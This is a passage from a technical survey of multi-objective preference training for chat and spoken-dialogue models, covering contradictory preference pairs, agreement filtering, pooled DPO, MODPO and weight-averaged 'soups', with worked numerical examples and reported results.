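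C never becomes a preferred example, although many listeners might choose it. It comes second on all three scores, and each rule for speech uses only the best-scoring recording as the preferred example.

Such contradictions can be common in text chat data. In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the pairs in which one reply is better on one goal and the other is better on another. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, the more helpful reply is the less harmless one in 54% of pairs. In HelpSteer, which rates more closely related qualities such as correctness and level of detail, they found conflicts in 12% of pairs when they compared three qualities and 18% when they compared five.

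They then built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were contradictory. The more contradictions a set contained, the worse the trained models did on both goals. One method they tested, which trains a separate model for each goal and averages the models' weights, produced models barely better than the starting model when 90% of the pairs were contradictory. But cleaner data narrowed the range of trade-offs that developers could reach by favouring one goal over the other.

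However, two unrelated rewards will disagree on half of all pairs by chance, so a high share of contradictory pairs does not prove that two qualities compete. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measures how often two reward models rank the same replies in the same order, using replies from a model trained for neither reward. On dialogue, the reward models disagreed systematically, so improving results on one goal usually worsened them on the other. On summaries, they agreed about half the time. For one pair of summary rewards that were almost independent, changing the weights on the rewards made little difference to the trained models. A developer who discarded every contradictory pair there would lose about half the data, even though the two rewards hardly conflict.

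### Averaging the scores

Developers can deal with contradictions at several stages. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how developers prepare preference data, groups methods by whether developers use them when a model writes the replies, when judges score them, or when the policy trains on them. Averaging, the simplest of these methods, is used at the scoring stage.

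*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first large sets of AI feedback for open chat models. It contains 63,967 instructions, each given to four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and included several sizes from the same family, to keep writing style from becoming a marker of quality. GPT-4 then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It compared all four replies to an instruction together, used a written standard for each score, and explained its scores.

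Averaging the four scores gives each reply a single number, and comparing replies by that number gives preference pairs. The dataset has 340,025 pairs, only about a ninth fewer than the roughly 384,000 that four replies per instruction allow. Ties between averages presumably account for much of the difference.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether separate scores produce a better reward model than a single overall grade. They trained one model on the average of GPT-4's separate scores and another on its overall grades, adding the same human preference data to both. Across four sets of human preferences, the model trained on averaged scores predicted people's choices 71.0% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the other. Most of the difference came from one set, where the results were 65.2% and 62.0%. GPT-4 saw the replies side by side when giving the separate scores but one at a time when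 giving the overall grades, so the advantage may come mostly from the side-by-side comparison rather than from splitting quality into four scores.

Averaging the scores of the example recordings takes an extra step, because UTMOS, word error rate and emotion similarity have different scales. Suppose a developer rescales each score so that the worst of the four recordings gets 0 and the best gets 1. The averages are then 0.67 for A, 0.63 for C, 0.37 for D and 0.33 for B. Pairing the best with the worst gives A over B, because A had the best result on two of the three scores. The emotion reward no longer produces an opposing pair, so the policy learns the flat delivery.

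### Keeping only pairs on which the rewards agree

A stricter approach is to accept a pair only if the preferred reply scores higher on every reward. Xu, Tong and colleagues proposed this test in *Reward Consistency* (2025) and extended the work in the published version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026). Of the six possible pairs among the four recordings, only C over D passes. The good example is now C, a balanced recording that none of the separate rules preferred, but the test discards the other five pairs.

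Xu and colleagues report that many pairs in existing data fail the test. In their preprint, they report that the preferred reply was no more harmless than the other in 40% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer that developers often use to train for helpfulness. In the published version, they report that 60% of pairs fail on helpfulness or harmlessness.

To test how the failing pairs affect training, they took a model already trained to be harmless and trained it further for helpfulness with DPO, using different subsets of an UltraFeedback sample. They measured harmlessness as the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier labeled safe. For helpfulness, they used GPT-4o to compare the answers with those of the model before any preference training.

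| Pairs used in the helpfulness stage | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only original pairs that conflict | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only original pairs that agree | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New pairs chosen by average score | 74.6% | 66.9% |
| New pairs that agree | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Training on the agreeing pairs caused no loss of harmlessness but produced only a fraction of the gain in helpfulness. Xu and colleagues suggest there may have been too few of these pairs. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the conflicting pairs were also only part of the dataset, yet they raised helpfulness more than the full dataset did. Much of the helpfulness gain from the original data seems to come from the pairs that conflict with harmlessness.

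The researchers make up for the loss by sampling new replies. For each prompt, a model writes eight, and reward models score them along with the original two. The researchers keep only pairs in which the same reply scores higher on every reward. From these they pick the pair with the largest gap on the goal currently in training, or on the average of all the rewards if they are training for several goals at once. In the last row of the table, helpfulness is within about a point of the score from training on all the original pairs, and harmlessness is 28 points higher.

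Choosing the pair with the largest gap matters, as does requiring agreement. In a further test on HelpSteer2, the full method reached 84.2% on harmlessness and 62.9% on helpfulness. Choosing a random agreeing pair for each prompt raised harmlessness slightly to 86.7% but lowered helpfulness to 55.0%. Removing the agreement test raised helpfulness to 69.6% but lowered harmlessness to 70.0%.

Xu and colleagues also trained for both goals at once, on a mixture of safety and helpfulness data. The model averaged 63.6% across the two measures when trained on the original pairs, 82.0% with new pairs chosen by average score, and 86.7% with new pairs that also passed the agreement test. About four-fifths of the 23-point improvement reported in the published version comes from writing new replies and choosing them by average score, and the rest comes from the agreement test.

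Sampling added a modest amount of computing time. For 10,000 prompts on eight graphics processors, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40, so the whole process took 1.38 times as long as training alone. Developers can also reuse the pairs, because pairs sampled from one model improved a different model too.

Xu and colleagues loosened the agreement test by adding back some pairs that narrowly failed it. With 10% of such pairs, helpfulness rose from 71.1% to 73.0% and harmlessness fell from 84.4% to 82.1%. With 20%, helpfulness reached 74.3%, but harmlessness fell to 75.0%. Developers can also choose which qualities the test covers. In a later stage that trained for truthfulness, leaving helpfulness out of the test raised harmlessness from 62.1% to 72.3%, lowered helpfulness from 76.1% to 72.9%, and left truthfulness unchanged.

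Even when all the rewards agree on which reply is better, both replies can be poor. Xu and colleagues tried two remedies with a smaller model, which writes more poor replies. Requiring a minimum gap between the rewards raised the average result from 71.4% to 72.2%, while requiring a minimum score for the preferred reply lowered it to 70.8%. Both changes are small, so this is weak evidence for either kind of threshold.

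Pairs on which all the rewards agree become rarer as rewards are added. If $K$ rewards were independent, they would all agree on a random pair with probability $2^{1-K}$, which is a half for two rewards, an eighth for four and about one in 16,000 for fifteen. Real rewards overlap, so the true figures are higher. With four goals (helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness and conciseness), Xu and colleagues still found enough such pairs to beat selection by average score on all four goals.

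*STAGE* (2026), which used fifteen rewards, sampled 16 replies to each of 20,000 prompts, enough for 2.4 million comparisons. It accepted ties, a looser standard than that of Xu and colleagues, but this filter and some sampling limits of its own still left fewer than 2,000 training examples. To get back to 20,000, it paired replies from different models instead. Arora and colleagues used far fewer rewards, only four, but ten recordings of one text may vary less than ten different texts, which would leave fewer clear wins on every score.

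### Writing replies that are better on every count

Li and colleagues start from the contradictory pairs that a filter would discard. If one reply is better on the first goal and the other on the second, they try to produce a new reply that beats both on both goals, then train the policy to prefer it to each original. In the example, the new reply would be a fifth recording with a UTMOS of 3.4, no word errors and an emotion similarity of 0.85. Preferring it to A and to B would contradict none of the three rewards.

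One method first trains a separate policy for each goal with DPO. It then drafts new replies by blending the policies' next-token predictions, using several weightings of the goals. A model reviews each draft and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The rewritten answer opens by stating that people have a right to make their own reproductive choices, but keeps most of the original advice word for word.

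A filter then accepts a new reply only if it scores higher than both originals on every reward. The filter computes these rewards from the trained policies' probabilities, using the DPO formula. Li and colleagues obtained 2,102 passing replies from 2,500 contradictory examples in BeaverTails (84%) and 369 from 582 in HelpSteer (63%). This loses much less data than discarding all the contradictory pairs, but it takes several rounds of generation for each prompt.

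The resulting models reached a better Pareto front than the methods they were compared with. Average gains on BeaverTails were 2.1 points in helpfulness and 3.0 in harmlessness, on the scales of the reward models used for testing. Removing the filter hurt results more than removing the rewriting step. The method did not help when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs that had no conflict.

The accepted replies were not always better on both goals. On HelpSteer, separate reward models used for testing scored the new replies 6% higher on correctness and 27% higher on level of detail than the better of the two original groups. On BeaverTails, the new replies were more harmless, but their average helpfulness was 0.4 points below that of the originals preferred for helpfulness. The filter had accepted them because its own reward scores were higher for them on both goals. A filter that relies on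 a weak judge of sound could make the same mistake with speech, accepting a recording as better on every goal when listeners would disagree.

Developers can also keep contradictory pairs and label what each one represents. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) does this for image generators, labeling each training pair with the rewards on which the preferred image wins. In the recordings example, A over B would carry the label "better quality, clearer, worse emotion", and B over A the reverse. The two pairs no longer contradict each other, because the model learns them as answers to different requests. After training, a user can ask for an image that does well on every reward. The labels come from reward models, so errors in those models still limit how well the method can work.

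## Combining the signals in offline preference training

Once developers have a set of preference pairs for each reward, the easiest next step is to merge the sets and run ordinary DPO on all of them (*pooling*). Arora and colleagues do this without choosing a weight for any reward.

### Dataset size acts as a weight

Let set $k$ contain $N_k$ of the $N$ pairs, and let $\mathcal{L}_k$ be the average DPO loss over that set. The average loss over the whole pool is

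$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pool}} = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_k$$

Training on the pool therefore minimises a weighted sum of the separate losses, with each set's share of the pairs as its weight. Arora and colleagues trained one joint model on all four sets and another without the emotion pairs, which gives these weights:

| Reward | Pairs | Weight with all four sets | Weight without emotion |
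|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the text | 51,100 | 31% | 35% |
| Audio quality | 32,000 | 19% | 22% |
| Intelligibility | 61,000 | 37% | 42% |
| Emotion | 21,600 | 13% | none |

The weights are inferred from the published counts, assuming that training draws every pair equally often. Arora and colleagues report only that they sample the sets jointly.

Emotion's influence on the policy can differ from its 13% weight because some pairs move the policy more than others, for example when their two replies differ in hundreds of speech tokens instead of ten words. The published settings list two passes through the data. If every run followed them, the joint run used each emotion pair twice, as often as the emotion-only run did, and also made two passes through 144,100 other pairs. If the number of updates had been fixed instead, the joint run would have made only about an eighth as many updates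 on emotion as the emotion-only run.

Developers can set the weights themselves by multiplying each set's loss by a chosen factor, or by drawing from some sets more often. To give the four rewards equal weight, they would multiply the loss on emotion pairs by 1.9 and the loss on intelligibility pairs by 0.68. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this version of pooling "DPO loss weighting" and use it as a baseline for their own method.

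### What DPO learns from contradictory labels

Pooled sets can contain the same two replies with opposite labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a convenient form of the DPO loss for this case, in which each reward assigns its own label to the same comparison. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels prefer reply A to reply B. With $z = \beta\,[g(A) - g(B)]$, where $g$ is again a reply's log ratio, the average loss is

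$$-p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy between the labels and the policy's own preference $\sigma(z)$, and it is lowest when the two match, at $\sigma(z) = p$. Solving for the gap gives

$$g(A) - g(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gap settles at about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of A against B by almost 4,800. With $\beta = 0.5$, the gap would be 1.7 and the odds would rise only about fivefold. If the labels all agree, the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

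The updates balance at this point because their sizes change as the gap grows. Suppose seven of ten labels favor A and three favor B. At the start, each label's update has a weight of 0.5, so the weights total 3.5 toward A and 1.5 toward B. Once the policy prefers A with probability 0.7, each label for A has a weight of only 0.3 and each label for B has a weight of 0.7, so both totals are 2.1. The updates from two contradictory labels are opposite only in direction. Li and colleagues describe the two losses as exact negatives of each other, but if they were, the updates would cancel at every gap and the policy would learn nothing from the pair.

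A short training run will probably stop well before the gap reaches 8.5. The same two recordings are also rarely compared dozens of times. The same balance applies more loosely to features that many pairs share. If calm delivery wins in 70% of the pairs where it differs between the two recordings, the labels will make the policy calmer, but only to a limited degree.

Pooling counts labels and ignores how much better one reply is than the other. Suppose spoken reply A scores 0.05 points higher than reply B on UTMOS and has one fewer word transcribed incorrectly, but is far worse on emotion. A wins two of the three labels, so with equal weights the policy learns to prefer it. Scalarization, which takes a weighted sum of the scores, could favour B if the scores are suitably scaled. The two methods can therefore produce different policies from the same judges, even with the same nominal weights.

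### When a trade-off has to appear

Two rewards that rank a pair of replies in opposite orders may not conflict overall, since a third reply might do well on both. The exact solution behind DPO, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, helps determine whether they conflict.

Suppose a policy can give only three replies, each equally likely before training. A crisp reply scores 2 for clarity and 0 for warmth, a tender reply scores 0 and 2, and a balanced reply scores 1.5 on both. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives these results. The last column is the KL divergence from the starting policy.

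| Trained on | Crisp | Tender | Balanced | Mean clarity | Mean warmth | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Clarity only | 72% | 1% | 27% | 1.84 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Average of both | 21% | 21% | 58% | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| Sum of both | 11% | 11% | 79% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

Training on clarity alone raises clarity from 1.17 to 1.84 but cuts warmth from 1.17 to 0.42. Training on the average improves both, but clarity reaches only 1.29, which is 0.55 lower than when training on clarity alone.

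Part of this shortfall comes from averaging rather than from conflict between the rewards. Averaging shrinks the reward differences between replies, so the policy moves less, with a KL of 0.12 against 0.45 for the clarity-only policy. Training on the sum makes those differences larger again, which raises the KL to 0.43 and clarity to 1.39. The remaining clarity gap of 0.45 arises because the reply that scores best on both rewards together is only fairly clear.

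A weaker penalty does not remove that gap. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the clarity-only policy always gives the crisp reply and scores 2, while the joint policy always gives the balanced reply and scores 1.5. If the balanced reply instead scores 2 on both rewards, training on clarity alone reaches 1.98 and training on the average reaches 1.79, and both approach 2 as the penalty weakens. A trade-off is therefore unavoidable under a weak penalty when no available reply is best on every reward. Even when such a reply exists, joint training can fall short under a strong penalty, because the penalty limits how much the policy can change and that change no longer depends on one reward alone.

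### Can joint training beat single-reward training on its own reward?

An ideal joint policy cannot have higher mean clarity than the ideal clarity-only policy without a larger KL. The ideal clarity-only policy maximizes mean clarity minus $\beta$ times the KL, and a joint policy with higher clarity and no larger KL would exceed that maximum. This holds regardless of how the rewards interact.

Real models can break the rule because they fail to meet its conditions, one of which is equal KL. DPO's $\beta$ discourages movement from the reference model but does not fix the final KL, so a pooled run can end up at a different KL because it makes more updates. With equal numbers of passes and the same batch size, the four-reward run of Arora and colleagues would have made 2.7 times as many updates as the intelligibility run and 7.7 times as many as the emotion run. Their list of training settings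 omits $\beta$, so a reader cannot tell how strongly the penalty constrained any of these models.

The rule also assumes that single-reward training finds the best policy for its reward. Training on a limited number of noisy pairs won't find it, and adding pairs from another reward may help. Recordings with a high UTMOS may also tend to be easier to transcribe, so audio-quality pairs could also teach the policy about intelligibility. This could be why the joint models of Arora and colleagues make fewer transcription errors than their intelligibility-only model.

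The rule applies only to the reward used in training. If the single-reward policy has exploited its judge, a joint model can beat it on a different measure, such as a listener's opinion, without any of these failures.

### The cost of fixing one weighting

A developer who trains on several rewards must choose how to weight them, and a user may want a different weighting. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), an economics paper, proves a result about the loss from that mismatch. It compares two designs. In the first, developers train the generator on a fixed weighting of several criteria. In the second, they leave the generator unchanged, wait until they know the weighting that matters, and then pick the best of its possible replies.

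The theorem assumes that the set of possible replies is finite, that the weighting in use has a positive chance of differing from the one in training, and that the two weightings then have different best replies. If the KL penalty is weak enough, choosing the weighting after training gives a higher expected score. The proof uses the exponential formula above to show that, as the penalty weakens, nearly all the probability goes to the best reply under the training weights, which is not the best under the new ones. Gans calls the loss from fixing the weights in training a "capability tax".

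In the three-reply example, suppose developers train on clarity alone, but users value clarity and warmth equally. The trained policy averages 1.13 on the users' measure, slightly below the untrained policy's 1.17. Picking the balanced reply would score 1.5. With a weaker penalty, the trained policy's score falls towards 1.0.

The comparison favours choosing afterwards, because the chooser can inspect every possible reply and never makes a mistake. Such a chooser beats the trained policy even on clarity, by 2 to 1.84. That gap closes as the penalty weakens, but the gap on the users' measure grows to 0.5 because the weighting is wrong. Real systems can sample only a few replies before they have to answer, and Gans accepts that training on a fixed weighting can be the better choice when time or computing power is short, as it often is for a spoken dialogue system. Gans also proves that training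 never does harm when the objective stays fixed and the reward measures it correctly. The harm comes from uncertainty about the weights, and developers can limit that harm with a stronger penalty or by keeping the weights adjustable.

### One preference model for each principle

An early way of making the weights explicit in AI feedback was to train a separate preference model for each quality. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, did this with twelve principles, including factuality, empathy, relevance and conciseness. The final stage uses PPO and so runs online, but the preference models learn from stored comparisons:

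1. A supervised model writes two replies to each prompt in a public dataset of conversations.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo picks the better reply on each principle separately, under the instruction to ignore all other qualities.
3. Each principle's labels train one preference model.
4. A scalarization function combines the models' scores into a single reward, and PPO trains the policy on it.

Williams tried seven functions for combining the scores. The simplest is a weighted sum, with weights fitted to human preferences by logistic regression. Five others take the lowest score, a softened version of the lowest score, a low quantile, the median or the geometric mean, and the last subtracts a penalty when the scores disagree. Different functions can lead to quite different policies. In the three-reply example, using the lowest score as the reward would give the balanced reply 91% of the probability, compared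 with 58% when using the average, and would raise both means to 1.45.

In Williams's experiments, the choice of function hardly mattered. The functions predicted human preferences about equally well, and the differences between the policies trained with them were within the noise, at least for a small GPT-2 model with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. This may be because many of the principles were correlated. If most scores rank two replies in the same order, most ways of combining the scores will too. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about rewards that conflict as sharply as clarity and warmth do in the example.

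Separate preference models worked clearly better than a single general one. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at every turn. Over 4,238 comparisons, they preferred the multi-principle version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, by a large margin. A second multi-principle version did as well as the model trained with a single full-size preference model, even though its own preference models were built on GPT-2-medium, which has about a twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B. The advantage of separate models shrank as the policy grew, and Williams warns that it may be smaller still for the largest systems.

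Visible weights let a developer find and correct unwanted preferences in the human data. For example, the fitted weight on avoiding sycophancy, or flattery, was negative, which means that people in the human dataset tended to choose the more flattering reply. A developer can set that weight to zero without collecting new labels. In a single preference model, the preference for flattery would be hidden inside the overall score. *LEMUR* (2026) argues similarly that, in reinforcement learning more generally, a single merged reward can confuse distinct objectives and dilute the signal from each expert source.

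Williams compared the multi-principle policy with one trained on general feedback, not with twelve policies trained on one principle each. The experiment supports splitting feedback into parts, but it does not measure how much combining the principles reduced empathy or factuality.

### MODPO: a weighted reward inside the DPO loss

Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, is the method that Zhou and colleagues set against loss weighting. It aims at the same policy as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards, without the reinforcement learning. Take two rewards, helpfulness with weight $a$ and harmlessness with weight $1-a$. For a pair of replies, let $\Delta r$ be the difference in helpfulness, $m$ the difference in harmlessness, and $\Delta g$ the gap between the log ratios. The best policy for the weighted reward satisfies

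$$a\,\Delta r + (1-a)\,m = \beta\,\Delta g$$

Solving for $\Delta r$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss on a pair with a helpfulness label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta g - (1-a)\,m}{a}\right)$$

Developers first train a reward model for harmlessness, which is used to compute $m$. They then train one policy for each value of $a$, using only the helpfulness pairs. With $a = 1$, the margin term disappears, leaving ordinary DPO. With more than two rewards, $m$ becomes a weighted sum of the differences in every reward except helpfulness.

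Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and the more helpful reply leads by 1 point on helpfulness but trails by 3 on harmlessness. The weighted reward is then 1 point higher for the less helpful reply, so the log-ratio gap should settle at −10. This is exactly MODPO's target, even though all its training labels are for helpfulness. With pooling, if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the more helpful reply wins 73% of the helpfulness labels and 5% of the harmlessness labels, or 39% overall, and the gap settles at −4.5. Pooling changes the gap in the right direction here but by less than half the right amount, because a label doesn't record the size of the lead on harmlessness.

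Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO for helpfulness and harmlessness on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. Two existing reward models took the place of human raters, so the researchers could score every policy on the true training goals. MODPO produced a range of trade-offs at least as good as reinforcement learning on the weighted reward did, and consistently better than DPO loss weighting did. The researchers suggest that loss weighting does worse partly because it learns two objectives at once from two noisy datasets, while MODPO learns them one at a time. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because refusing to answer is an easy strategy to discover.

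MODPO also took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours rather than 13.8 for the safety task, and 9.4 rather than 34.0 for long answers to factual questions. On the factual questions, giving more weight to relevance, accuracy or completeness lowered the overall preference score only slightly, so the steep trade-off on BeaverTails does not occur with every pair of goals. All the evaluations used automatic judges, and none tested multi-turn dialogue.

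MODPO's margin requires explicit reward models, and *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) objects that having to train them again gives up some of DPO's efficiency. MODPO was also one of the methods that contradictory pairs harmed in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

### Does the amount of contradiction predict the trade-off?

If developers could tell before training which rewards conflict, they would know when a single joint model is enough. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether this is possible, using MODPO on seven combinations of helpfulness and another quality. They first counted how often the two labels contradict each other, then trained models with several weights and recorded when both scores rose above those of the supervised starting model. They tested length twice, once with a reward for longer replies and once with a reward for shorter ones.

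| Quality trained with helpfulness | Source of scores | Contradictory pairs | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer replies | People | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter replies | People | 77% | None |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18% | None |
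| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19% | None |

On HelpSteer's human-scored data, how often two rewards agreed was a good guide to the effect of training on both. When helpfulness was combined with correctness, even a model that gave helpfulness a weight of only 0.1 improved on it, from 0.62 to 0.70, while correctness rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Joint training on two rewards that nearly always agree looks safe on this data.

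The guide failed on the UltraFeedback data scored by GPT-4. Instruction following, honesty and truthfulness conflicted with helpfulness less often than complexity did. The starting model's answers that scored higher on one quality also tended to score higher on the other, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.88, but every trained model got worse on the second quality at every weight.

Tsoi and Dönmez trace much of this to repetition. Some of the UltraFeedback models wrote answers of about 970 words, and more than 95% of their answers repeated at least one four-word sequence. When the researchers blocked repetition during generation, without retraining, answers became about half as long and the helpfulness and truthfulness scores both rose by 0.10 to 0.15. A good part of the loss therefore came from rambling, which a developer who saw only the original scores would have mistaken for a conflict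 between helpfulness and truthfulness. On HelpSteer, blocking repetition made little difference.

The experiment does not show that AI labels caused the problem, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, and the researchers used Llama-2-7B for one and Alpaca-7B, an older model fine-tuned on machine-written examples, for the other. They also trained each model only once. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on automatic judges alone when measuring joint training, and to check the length and repetition of the replies before blaming a drop on competing rewards.

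### Averaging the weights of separately trained models

Developers can also keep the rewards apart throughout training and combine the finished models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one supervised model and train a copy on each reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i$$

The coefficients $\lambda_i$ add up to one, and developers can choose them after training by testing different blends. With two rewards, a soup needs two training runs however many trade-offs users ask for, while MODPO and training on weighted rewards both need a new run for each trade-off. Because developers choose the coefficients last, a soup also avoids much of the problem that Gans describes.

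The three-reply example shows why averaging the parameters of two neural networks can work. Suppose the policy's only parameters are the log-probabilities of the three replies. The clarity model and the warmth model each give the balanced reply 27%, less than before training. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives the balanced reply 58% and the other two 21% each, exactly the policy that results from training on the average reward. The balanced reply comes out ahead because both models give it a moderate probability, while each gives almost none to the other's most likely reply. Real networks are more complex, and Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses that they test by experiment. One is that a model with blended parameters scores at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the separate models' scores. The other is that the blended models lie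 on the Pareto front of what the training procedure can reach. Both hypotheses depend on the separate models staying close to a common starting point.

The hypotheses mostly held. With LLaMA-7B and two reward models for summaries, the blends traced nearly the same front as separate reinforcement learning runs on weighted rewards. Measured by the area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, the blends scored 0.367 on news against 0.340 for the weighted runs, and 1.176 on Reddit posts against 1.186. The researchers also averaged four models of a conversational assistant, each trained on a different reward model. This is weaker evidence about conflicting rewards, because all four reward models judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in how their developers had built them.

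Rame and colleagues trained one image generator on each of two measures of aesthetic quality, ava and cafe. A blend of the two models with 10% or 20% of the cafe model scored higher on ava than the model trained on ava alone. By the argument about equal KL, a blend could outscore an optimal ava model on ava only by moving further from the starting point. More likely, the ava model had not reached its optimum and averaging corrected some of its errors.

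Soups helped less on other tasks. When the researchers trained models to locate small, medium or large objects in pictures, improving performance on small objects reduced it on large ones, and averaging the three models equally did about as well as the model before training. Joint reinforcement learning did no better. The same can happen in chat, as it did when Li and colleagues averaged models trained on mostly contradictory pairs. Two models that learn opposite preferences from nearly every pair tend to change their parameters in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels much of what they learned.

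Later work has examined this weakness more closely. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) tested every pairing of 70 image-recognition models and found that merging helped when training had changed the two models in similar directions, and helped less as the directions diverged. The models differed in their training settings, not their rewards, so the finding applies to chat models only by analogy. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the separate models differ too much, the merged one may do poorly on every reward.

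Tsoi and Dönmez tested merging on helpfulness and harmlessness. They had trained MODPO models at six weightings of the two rewards and wanted the trade-offs in between. They tried using the nearest existing model and averaging the two neighbouring ones. Both methods took much less compute than a new training run and widened the choice of trade-offs, but neither consistently matched a model trained directly at the desired weighting. The models they averaged had already learned from both rewards, which is an easier case than merging two specialists.

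Newer methods borrow from both approaches. According to *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), Bone Soups trains each ingredient on a mixture of rewards instead of a single one, which improves the resulting front. *Evolutionary Soups* replaces the fixed coefficients with small networks that set a different blend for each layer and each prompt. A blend that depends on the prompt can give warmth more weight when a user reports a death than when she asks for a train time.

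## Sending each reward to the part of the reply it judges

A reward's weight sets how much it counts, but not which part of a reply it changes. In a spoken reply, a coherence score depends only on the words and a voice-quality score depends mostly on the sound, yet ordinary DPO and GRPO use each score to train both the words and the sound. Several groups now apply each reward only to the tokens it scores, though they disagree about whether rewards should train the sound at all.

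### One score for words and sound

GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage. Suppose the policy samples four replies to the user whose dog has died, and each reply's reward is the sum of a score for its words and a score for its sound. The words are either kind ("I'm so sorry. How long did you have him?") or irrelevant ("Dogs are popular pets in many countries").

| Reply | Words | Sound | Sum | Shared advantage | Advantage on words alone | Advantage on sound alone |
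|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind words, warm voice | 9 | 8 | 17 | +1.40 | +1 | +1 |
| Kind words, flat voice | 9 | 3 | 12 | +0.23 | +1 | −1 |
| Irrelevant words, warm voice | 2 | 8 | 10 | −0.23 | −1 | +1 |
| Irrelevant words, flat voice | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1.40 | −1 | −1 |

The reply with kind words in a flat voice has an above-average sum, so training makes its flat delivery more likely. The reply with irrelevant words in a warm voice has a below-average sum, so training makes its warm delivery less likely. Over all four replies these errors cancel, and training still makes warm voices more likely. But a small group rarely contains every combination. If the policy had sampled only these two replies, the flat voice would have an advantage of +1 and the warm voice −1.

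For a model that writes its words first, a short calculation gives the average effect. Let $s$ be the text, $a$ the speech tokens and $x$ the context. The text score changes the speech tokens, on average, by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{text}}(s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, s)\,\big] = 0$$

For a given text, $r_{\text{text}}$ is constant, and the gradient of a recording's log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own recordings because their probabilities add up to one. So the text score adds only noise to the gradient for the speech tokens. The sound score's effect on the text tokens, $\mathbb{E}[\,r_{\text{sound}}(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(s \mid x)\,]$, does not vanish. It makes the policy more likely to write texts that it voices well, such as short replies with easy words, which a developer may not want. This calculation leaves out GRPO's clipping and division by the standard deviation.

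Training on a shared score can still work well. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained Kimi-Audio to adapt its replies to how the user speaks. For example, a user who mentions a new shopping mall nearby should get a cheerful answer if they sound happy about it and a sympathetic one if they sound angry. Their judge transcribes both sides, labels the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, describes the tone of the reply, and has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well the reply fits. This judge was too slow for online training, so they trained a single faster model to imitate it, using 320,000 scored replies.

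They then ran GRPO with groups of eight. Kimi-Audio predicts a text token and an audio token together at each step, so both receive the same advantage and share one clipping ratio. On the researchers' benchmark, the original model scored 2.35, supervised training on example replies raised that to 3.96, and GRPO raised it to 4.38. Ten outside listeners gave the three versions average ratings of 2.70, 4.00 and 4.30.

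It is harder to tell whether the words or the voice improved. Under the rating guide, a reply gets 4 points if its content fits but its tone adds nothing, and 5 only if the voice fits too. Better words could therefore account for much of the gain, and Yang and colleagues do not score content and style separately. They also found that without the KL penalty, the model did much worse on VoiceBench, a test of general abilities, while too strong a penalty limited the improvement in fit.

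### Splitting the reply's probability

A reward can apply to only part of a reply because the reply's log-probability is the sum of a text term, $\log \pi(s \mid x)$, and a speech term, $\log \pi(a \mid x, s)$, each of which is a sum over its own tokens. The exact probability of a recording on its own would add up every text that could have led to it, but Arora and colleagues keep only the text that the model wrote.

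The log ratio in the DPO loss splits in the same way, so the gap between a better and a worse reply is

$$\Delta g = \Delta g_{\text{text}} + \Delta g_{\text{speech}}$$

The two replies in each audio or emotion pair share the same text, so $\Delta g_{\text{text}}$ is zero and those rewards train only the speech tokens. In coherence pairs, the speech term does not cancel, and Arora and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the loss.

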